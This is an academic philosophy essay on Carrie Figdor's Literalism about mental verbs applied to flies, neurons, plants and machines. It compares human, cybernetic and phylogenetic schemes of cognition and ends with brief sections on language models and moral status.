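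In the same paper, Figdor offers linguistic evidence against the Metaphor view. "Pirouette" specifies something ballet dancers do, so it sounds figurative when applied to a planet, while "rotate" has no such restriction. Linguists call "pirouette" a troponym of "rotate", because to pirouette is to rotate in a particular manner. Figdor argues that if mental verbs were restricted to humans, they should behave like "pirouette": specialised, infrequent, and metaphorical-sounding when applied to anything else. She finds that they do not fit this pattern. "Want", for example, is a general verb, and "covet" is one of its troponyms.

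Scientists have also long used these verbs in the same way. In 1962 the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described a cell as "preferring" a slit of a specific width and orientation, in an otherwise ordinary report of their results.

In *Pieces of Mind*, Figdor considers several tests for metaphor, based on implied comparison, troponyms, and incongruity between a verb and its subject. She concludes that the tests either are inconclusive or presuppose that mental verbs have a specifically human core of meaning. For example, "neurons prefer" sounds incongruous to someone who already thinks that only creatures like us have preferences, but Literalists reject that assumption.

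Schwitzgebel, in *Against the mind package view of minds* (2020), suggests that the sense of absurdity comes from a tacit assumption that mental properties come as a package, so that anything with preferences must also have feelings. He rejects this assumption and holds that our patterns of mindedness resemble those of plants, worms and bacteria, even if those organisms lack the whole package.

The evidence about verbs is weaker than Figdor needs. A general verb can still restrict its subjects. "Eat" is more general than "munch", but it applies only to things that take in food, and "want" might similarly require a subject with a mind. Decades of steady use do count against a live metaphor, but a metaphor can also become a technical term with a new literal meaning. Physicists now speak literally of electric current without meaning that a liquid is flowing. If "prefer" has changed in the same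 way, both the Metaphor view and Literalism are wrong.

### The Technical view

Figdor considers the Technical view her strongest competitor. In its behaviourist version, "the fly decides" means only that the fly behaves in ways that fit the model, while "the juror decides" refers to a mental process. Figdor objects that its defenders have no principled reason to interpret the two sentences differently, and that they must be behaviourists about both flies and people or about neither.

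Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Dennett interprets ascriptions of these states to humans in the same way as all other ascriptions of them. The stance therefore can't justify saying that people really have beliefs while attributing beliefs to flies is merely a convenient description.

Machery's version of the argument, in *What do plants and bacteria want* (2020), doesn't depend on a line between species. He argues that most of the new uses extend senses the words already had, and that these senses may be behaviourist. "Prefer" is a plausible example. Psychologists report that four-month-olds prefer displays resembling human walking, and in such studies this usually means that the infants look at them longer. Researchers classified the midbrain neurons by their firing rates. "Prefer" could have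 much the same thin sense in both cases and a richer one when a voter prefers a candidate.

Figdor replies that Literalism is still the better interpretation. For "prefer", Machery's proposal seems at least as good. It is less convincing for "decide", because the experiments on flies were about an internal process of accumulating evidence, which a purely behavioural sense would leave out. The right interpretation may differ from one verb to another, so an argument about fruit flies deciding cannot settle what "prefer" means.

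In the other version of the Technical view, the words refer to what Figdor calls exsanguinated properties, meaning human capacities drained of blood. Dennett is her main example. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, describes Dennett as applying the intentional stance to the brain and attributing increasingly simple psychological capacities to it. Dennett suggests that part of a brain can "sort of" believe that there is an open door ahead, much as a young child "sort of" believes that her father is a doctor.

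The comparison has some force, because belief seems to come in degrees within a single human life and a gradual scale would help explain how mindless parts could make up a mind. Bennett and Hacker accept the example of the child but reject the comparison. The child satisfies some of the ordinary criteria for belief, since she can say "Daddy is a doctor" and point to his office, whereas part of a brain satisfies none. They also complain that if brain parts only sort of believe things, their beliefs only sort of explain anything.

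Figdor objects that the view needs three scales to match. Meanings must run from full to weakened, capacities from full-blooded to faint, and entities from complex to simple, with humans at the top of each scale. But removing the everyday associations of "decide" might leave deciding itself, without the features that happen to accompany it in people, rather than a weaker kind of deciding. She adds that a homuncular functionalist can dismiss any capacity found in a part of the brain as not the real one, which would make the theory impossible to refute.

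Dennett's example partly supports Figdor. The child is human, and her belief is partial because she has a poor understanding of what a doctor is. A scale based on understanding is reasonable, but adult humans can also fall low on it. Being nonhuman is not in itself a reason to place a creature lower.

### Different without being lesser

Figdor defends Literalism by ruling out alternatives, but she doesn't rule out a position between it and the versions of the Technical view that she considers. The Notre Dame reviewer suggests that psychological words might refer to capacities in other species that are fully cognitive and similar to ours, but distinct. Comparative psychologists already accept that cognitive capacities come in different varieties across species. Figdor objects that the Technical view makes humans the standard for full-blooded capacities, but this objection doesn't apply here,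 because the reviewer's option ranks neither the human nor the nonhuman capacity above the other.

Figdor could reply that varieties of a capacity are still the same capacity, as different kinds of vision are all vision. That may be true of deciding, but she would need to show it, since flies and people might reach similar choices by different processes. Treating those processes as two related capacities would not imply that the fly's is inferior.

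The choice does matter to Figdor's conclusion, in the 2014 paper, that discoveries about nonhumans can contribute directly to understanding the nature of psychological capacities. Researchers who experiment on flies are studying deciding itself if flies have the same capacity as people, but if the flies' capacity is only similar, they need a further reason to apply the results to people.

### Gold and family resemblance

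Figdor often compares mental words to "gold". People originally identified gold by its appearance. Chemists then discovered that its atomic number makes something gold, so pyrite isn't gold even though it looks like it. She argues that scientific evidence should likewise take priority over our impressions of which things make decisions.

García Rodríguez thinks the comparison commits her to essentialism, the view that all members of a kind share a fixed set of features that nothing else has. Gold fits this pattern, but he doubts mental kinds do. He proposes the No-Core view, on which the members of a mental category are related by family resemblance. Each has some features from an open-ended list, but they need not all have the same ones.

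His list includes flexible behaviour, fitting a mathematical model, conscious feeling, conceptual content, following communal norms and the ability to take another's point of view. Humans have all of these features. Neurons behave flexibly, fit models and, on his reading of Figdor, follow communal norms, but they lack conscious feeling. They can still belong to the category, though not as typical members.

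Gold also has a hidden essence, whereas García Rodríguez thinks we can often see mental states directly, as when we see joy in a smile. People sometimes misread expressions, as they do with the chimpanzee Ham's grin. García Rodríguez replies that we also make mistakes about colours, and nobody concludes that colours are hidden. On his account, the brain's mechanisms sustain mental states but are not their hidden essence.

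In his later reply, García Rodríguez reports that Figdor rejects essentialism and considers the No-Core view compatible with Literalism. However, she wondered whether calling humans typical was another way of calling everything else exsanguinated. He answers that if apples are typical fruits, cucumbers are not, since we don't eat them for dessert, but a cucumber is not a lesser fruit than an apple.

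He understandably took Figdor for an essentialist. In the fourth blog post she asks which features of human capacities are "essential to them", and elsewhere she writes that models can help separate the human details from "what it is to have that capacity". Without essentialism, the comparison with gold shows only that science can correct our use of a word. The claim that a mental word has the same reference across species also becomes weaker, because a fly and a juror could both decide, by belonging to the same family, without having any particular feature in common. Literalism would still hold, but studying flies might teach us little about jurors.

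The No-Core view also admits too much. Fitting a mathematical model is on the list, and García Rodríguez says that having any one feature on it is enough, so Figdor's imagined body of water would count as an untypical decider. The philosopher Ned Block called it chauvinism to withhold mental properties from things that have them, and liberalism to ascribe them to things that don't. Drayson complains that Figdor worries about chauvinism and ignores the risk of liberalism, and the same complaint applies to the No-Core view. García Rodríguez could require more than one feature, but he would then have to say which combinations are enough.

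### Starting from people

García Rodríguez thinks the human case helps us extend mental words, as long as we treat humans as typical members and not the only ones. Figdor also starts from people. In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, she says an activity such as rotating is unmysterious wherever it occurs if we have some prior familiarity with it and objective constraints on where it occurs. For rotating, we get the familiarity from spinning tops and ballerinas, and the constraints from the equations of angular momentum. For mental capacities, the familiarity comes from our own case, and Figdor expects mathematical models to provide the constraints.

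Bennett and Hacker would deny that the meaning of a mental word can be separated in this way from the behavioural grounds for using it, since they take those grounds to be part of its meaning. A commenter on the second blog post made a related point, asking what better evidence there could be of what a choice is than actual choices. Any account of choosing does have to cover actual choices, but we can't learn from them alone which of their features matter. For example, all jurors have a pulse when they reach a verdict, but that is no reason to think that deciding requires one.

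We can therefore start from humans without making them the criterion, but then we need something else to settle the difficult cases. For gold, we can use atomic number, which rules out pyrite. Figdor's mathematical models don't yet settle the difficult cases of deciding, as her concession about the body of water shows. Until something does, people will probably go on judging such cases by their resemblance to humans.

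## Evolution, artificial systems and the later form of Figdor's view

Figdor's book is about organisms and their parts, but she did not exclude machines on principle. In *Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, she called the restriction of psychological words to biology "empirical, not conceptual or logical" and added that it might well be temporary, given advances in artificial intelligence.

This openness suits an argument from mathematical models. The drift-diffusion equations contain no term for neurons, so if a machine's choices fitted them, there would be similar grounds for saying that it decides as there are for the fly. But the equations alone could not rule out that a body of water decides, either. Since 2022 Figdor has looked to evolutionary biology for a standard that is not based on humans but is strict enough to settle difficult cases. It is less clear which mental capacities machines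 could have by that standard.

### Three schemes and what they let us infer

The 2023 paper that describes the human scheme compares it with two others. Figdor uses the term "cybernetic cognition" for information processing in feedback control systems, which monitor the effects of their actions and adjust accordingly. Alan Turing, and later Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, showed that a machine could reproduce the input-output relations associated with human thinking. Norbert Wiener added that the processing must serve the goals of an agent responding to its environment. Agency could be taken for granted in the human scheme because people are agents.

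Under the cybernetic scheme, it doesn't matter what a system is made of. Philosophers call this principle medium-independence, and it makes the scheme's definitions very broad. For example, František Baluška and Michael Levin define memory roughly as a change in a system's internal structure that is caused by a specific experience and alters how the system later responds. A person, a plant or a robot could have memory in this sense.

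Phylogenetic cognition is named after phylogeny, the evolutionary tree that relates species by descent. Under this approach, researchers define cognitive abilities the way evolutionary biologists define other evolved traits. Like the cybernetic scheme, the approach disregards many differences between species, but researchers may find that some facts about bodies and their development matter.

The schemes differ most in practice when we infer cognitive abilities from behaviour. Suppose a woman behaves in a certain way because she has some cognitive ability, and another individual behaves in much the same way. On the human scheme, we can confidently infer the same ability only if the other individual is human; otherwise we can infer at most something similar. On the cybernetic scheme, we can be equally confident about any organism or machine, provided the same model captures the behaviour.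 On the phylogenetic scheme, our confidence should depend on how closely the organism is related to species that have the ability. We also don't have to start from a human case, and could instead reason from one bird to another.

### Characters and phenotypes

Biologists distinguish a character, which is a trait defined across species, from a phenotype, which is one species' way of having it. The forelimb is a character that biologists identify partly by its position in the body and its developmental origin, so a bat's wing and a monkey's arm are both forelimbs despite their different shapes and uses. The human arm is another phenotype of the same character, and is no more the standard for what counts as a forelimb than the wing or the monkey's arm.

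Superficial likeness is a poor guide to characters. A narwhal's tusk and a human canine tooth are the same character, though they look and function very differently. Definitions that don't mention one species also leave room for discovery. People thought menopause was unique to humans until researchers found it in killer whales and pilot whales. Nobody could have discovered this if the definition of menopause had required a human lifespan. It would be a substantial finding that a character is unique to humans, whereas every human phenotype is trivially so.

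Figdor (2024) uses this distinction in *Individuating Cognitive Characters* to argue that the charge of anthropomorphism is "a red herring". Another species either has a character that humans have or lacks it, and it never has the human phenotype. Once we know that the tusk is a canine tooth and how it differs from ours, asking whether it is "human-like" settles nothing further. This answers the complaint about the word, but not the complaint about bias.

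Vision researchers have already revised a definition in this way. Stereopsis is the ability to get depth information from the differences between what two eyes see. Charles Wheatstone demonstrated it in people in 1838, and for a long time scientists thought only humans had it. Researchers then found it in macaques in 1970 and in praying mantises in 1983. The mantis compares motion and changes in brightness between its two eyes, whereas people can use differences between still images. Unlike a person, the mantis cannot pick out perfectly camouflaged prey that stays still.

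Vivek Nityananda and Jenny Read responded in 2017 by redefining stereopsis as the ability to gain information about three-dimensional structure by comparing what an animal sees at the same time along different lines of sight. Under this definition, an animal doesn't need two eyes. A mantis shrimp, for example, gets several lines of sight from one eye. Some psychologists object that true stereopsis includes an experience of depth. Figdor can grant that the experience belongs to the human phenotype but deny that it belongs to the character.

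Figdor calls this kind of work conceptual testing, to distinguish it from testing whether a given species has the ability. The mantis work depended on researchers having provisionally accepted, decades earlier, that mantises had stereopsis. García Rodríguez objected to a similar assumption that flies decide. In the case of stereopsis, at least, researchers did not attribute the ability to every candidate species. Chameleons have binocular vision but haven't shown stereopsis, so researchers had to give up the hypothesis that the two always go together.

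### What the scrub jay remembers

As an example from cognition, Figdor uses episodic memory, which the psychologist Endel Tulving defined in 1972 as storing and retrieving information about dated events and their relations in time and space. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested for it in scrub jays, birds that hide food and retrieve it later. The jays hid peanuts and wax worms. They prefer the worms, but the worms soon spoil. When the experimenters let the jays return after a short interval, they went for the worms. After a longer interval, they retrieved the peanuts instead. They evidently recalled what they had hidden, where, and how long ago, which was enough to meet Tulving's definition of episodic memory.

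Sceptics replied that the jays need not have re-experienced hiding anything. In 2005 Tulving added a requirement for episodic memory, autonoetic consciousness, in which one relives a past event and conceives of oneself as part of the experience. He held that only humans have it, so jays could at best have something resembling episodic memory.

Timothy Allen and Norbert Fortin dropped the new requirement. Figdor thinks this makes the concept less useful, because it becomes harder to separate episodic memory from semantic memory, the memory of general facts. In 2009, Clayton and James Russell instead kept the requirement but weakened it. They proposed that re-experiencing an event takes only a perceptual perspective on it, such as the spatial viewpoint from which the animal originally saw the food. When adult humans re-experience an event, the experience also includes a concept of the self,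 but a jay's would not, just as its original experience did not.

The three schemes lead to different conclusions about jays. If human memory defines the ability, jays have only an "episodic-like" memory. On the cybernetic definition, jays and people both have memory, and episodic memory is not a separate category. If episodic memory is a character, jays may have their own form of genuine episodic memory, or only humans may have it.

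Clayton and Russell's revision adds no evidence that jays re-experience anything. It changes only the standard applied to the behaviour reported in 1998. Figdor calls the proposal speculative, and her use of it assumes that some animals are conscious and that episodic memory is a distinct kind. A follower of Tulving can also object that Clayton and Russell are describing something other than episodic memory. The mantis researchers could test whether a mantis finds a camouflaged target, but nobody has an agreed test for whether a jay sees the hiding place again in memory. Still, the example serves Figdor's purpose, because it shows how one could define a sophisticated cognitive ability without making it human by definition or attributing it to every creature that learns.

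### Plants and the limits of generosity

Figdor can reject the human standard without accepting every new ascription. Plants lack cognition on the human scheme because they are too unlike us, but they have it on the cybernetic scheme because they use environmental feedback to modify their behaviour. On the phylogenetic scheme, the question is open until researchers define the relevant characters and find out which branches of the tree have them.

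In *Why Plant Cognition Is Not (Yet) Out of the Woods*, Figdor (2024) accepts that plant behaviour is flexible and adaptive, and that plants share genetic, molecular and behavioural traits with animals. She argues that advocates of plant cognition have not shown that cognitive processes best explain what plants do. She also sees no clear scientific value in their use of neurobiological language, and thinks their advocacy could interfere with efforts to trace how cognition evolved.

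"Plants decide" was one of Figdor's original examples, but her emphasis has since changed. In 2014 she wanted philosophers to stop explaining such reports away, and ten years later she was asking the scientists for better grounds. The two positions are consistent, since one can take a statement literally and still think its supporters haven't made their case.

Figdor had already raised a broader version of this worry in 2022 about basal cognition, the view that all living things have cognitive abilities. Its proponents define decision making as, roughly, combining information from several sources and acting on it, usually towards a goal. If bacteria and people have the same ability in this sense, the evolution of complex cells and many-celled bodies may have left that ability unchanged, even though evolution changed behaviour enormously. Figdor finds this highly implausible but does not claim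 to have refuted it. The view would need evidence of behavioural characters that span all life, which a broad definition does not provide.

### Where machines fit

The cybernetic scheme easily accommodates artificial systems. Figdor notes that, from this perspective, the neurobiologist J. Z. Young was right to regard a computer as just another experimental animal. Under the scheme, a computational model of a brain would also have genuine cognition, not just something analogous to it. Physicalists who keep the human scheme must deny machines full cognition, though they can grant them a lesser, "proto-" version.

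The phylogenetic scheme is harder to apply. In the 2022 paper Figdor argues that evolution is compatible only with a functionalism that denies medium-independence, because animals behave with their bodies, and bodies and behaviour evolved together. Defining a behaviour without any connection to structure would treat it as something that hadn't evolved. The 2024 paper on characters similarly concludes that researchers cannot use a purely functional definition of a cognitive character until they add something about structure.

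These claims concern organisms and don't imply that a machine could not think. In 2023 Figdor treated the general question as unresolved, because nobody knows which biological details matter to cognition. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta has pointed out that computational models of the brain omit features of neurons that matter. If few biological details matter, phylogenetic cognition could be a more restricted form of cybernetic cognition, but if many do, the two schemes may be about different things.

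A robot with two cameras illustrates the difficulty, though Figdor does not discuss one. It can compare two lines of sight and recover three-dimensional structure, so it satisfies the wording of Nityananda and Read's definition. But it belongs to no species, so biologists cannot place it on the tree of life or ask which ancestral trait its stereopsis evolved from. They introduced the concept of a character to answer questions of that kind. The phylogenetic scheme might therefore count neither for nor against attributing such capacities to machines.

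Figdor has since addressed the question more directly. According to the summary of her early 2026 research fellowship, *Biological Modality and the Mind/Body Problem*, comparative researchers increasingly claim that cognition and consciousness require a brain, or at least neurons. Figdor objects that exceptions are common in biology, and that ruling out artificial cognition and consciousness "seems premature". But the project also aims to clarify the limits to functional equivalence between living tissue and its artificial counterparts, so she evidently expects some limits.

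*The 21st Century Mind-Body Problem* (Figdor 2026), published in August, takes up AI consciousness directly. According to the abstract, comparative research is turning the old problem of how the human mind relates to the human body into the problem of arranging many types of mind in a hierarchy whose connection to phylogeny is not accidental. Figdor adds that this bears on claims about whether AI consciousness is possible, but the abstract does not indicate whether it makes such consciousness more or less likely. A necessary connection between types of mind and phylogeny would seem to count against conscious machines, but it would rule them out only if it held for all possible minds and not just those that evolved on Earth.

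### Does a shared model still show a shared capacity?

The later papers appear to weaken the argument that, since a model of human decisions also fits flies, flies probably decide too. This is an interpretation, because those papers don't return to the argument. In 2023 Figdor treated inferring a capacity from a shared model as characteristic of the cybernetic scheme. On the phylogenetic scheme, the fly's evolutionary distance from us should lower our confidence that it decides. According to the 2022 paper, functional descriptions may pick out only superficial similarities.

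Distantly related species can share a character. Birds, mammals and amphibians seem to have evolved communication by sound independently, and biologists count it as one character in all of them. Deciding might likewise have evolved independently in flies and people. To establish this, researchers would first have to define deciding as a character, and a good fit with the drift-diffusion model cannot provide that definition.

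Figdor mentions in passing that such a definition might identify an ancestral decision-making character that bacteria and primates share, and another, derived from it, that only primates have. A fly and a juror would then both decide in the broad sense, but the juror would also do something the fly cannot. This would preserve Literalism for the broad sense, and it explains sameness of reference better than a shared equation does. It also excludes the body of water, which has no ancestors and so cannot express an evolved character. But the same reasoning may also exclude machines, contrary to what Figdor hoped in 2018.

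The 2023 paper causes another problem for Literalism, because Figdor says in it that talk of cognition is "massively ambiguous" between the three schemes and that each has a legitimate claim to the word. If so, a botanist who uses "memory" cybernetically and a psychologist who uses it for the human ability are not referring to the same thing. This is close to the Technical view, except that it doesn't assume the botanist's version is inferior. Figdor could answer that scientists ought to adopt definitions that give each word a single reference, but Literalism was supposed to be the best interpretation of what scientists already write.

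### Language models

Philosophers and computer scientists have had a similar argument about language models, the systems behind chatbots, without relying on phylogeny. In 2024 Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf described two anthropocentric biases in judging these models. One is to conclude from a failed test that a model lacks an ability, when something incidental to the ability caused the failure. The other is to dismiss a success because the model reached the answer differently from a person. The second bias resembles the mistake of defining an ability by its human phenotype. But a critic who thinks biological details matter to cognition could accept that the model's method is no worse than ours and still doubt that the model is thinking.

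In 2025 Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling and colleagues replied to attempts to debunk the attribution of minds to language models. They found the debunking arguments serious but not decisive, and were more willing to attribute beliefs to such systems than consciousness. The same year, Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng criticised the opposite habit, arguing that researchers who model their methods on human beings overlook better ways to build and study these systems. Figdor's distinction is compatible with both criticisms, because a human phenotype can be the wrong standard for dismissing a machine as well as the wrong template for understanding one.

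### Moral status

If many more creatures have cognitive abilities, people may wonder whether they owe those creatures more. According to Smortchkova, Figdor says in the book that Literalism requires no change in social and moral boundaries in the short term but might lead to one in the long term. Smortchkova finds this "a bit underwhelming". She accepts that a new account of what words refer to need not have immediate moral consequences, but she thinks Figdor's further claim that nonhumans can really have these capacities strengthens the case for extending moral status now.

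Literalism by itself has no such consequence, because it could be true even if every statement that flies decide were false. Even if such a statement were true, it might matter little morally, since a fly that decides between two odours does not obviously have a moral claim on anyone. Smortchkova's point is stronger where people have used a cognitive ability to justify a privilege. If jays have their own form of episodic memory, a defender of human superiority can no longer appeal to episodic memory as such, and has to explain why the human form deserves more consideration.

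Figdor is less conciliatory in her other writings than in the answer Smortchkova criticises. In *Non-Anthropocentric Psychology and the Grounds of Moral Status* (2018), a conference abstract from the same year as the book, she asks whether cognition should remain a criterion of full moral status. In *The Psychological Speciesism of Humanism*, she criticises humanists who assign all humans the highest moral status because of their supposedly superior cognitive abilities, and argues that this reasoning resembles common justifications for discrimination among humans.

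Neither text explains what we would owe a machine. Someone who gave up cognition as the criterion might turn to sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain. Jonathan Birch does so in *The Edge of Sentience*, which covers animals and AI. In a 2026 review listed on PhilPeople, Figdor writes that Birch seeks to protect beings whose sentience scientists still dispute by appealing to a widely accepted duty not to cause gratuitous suffering. On that approach, a machine could deserve some precaution before anyone had decided whether it thinks.
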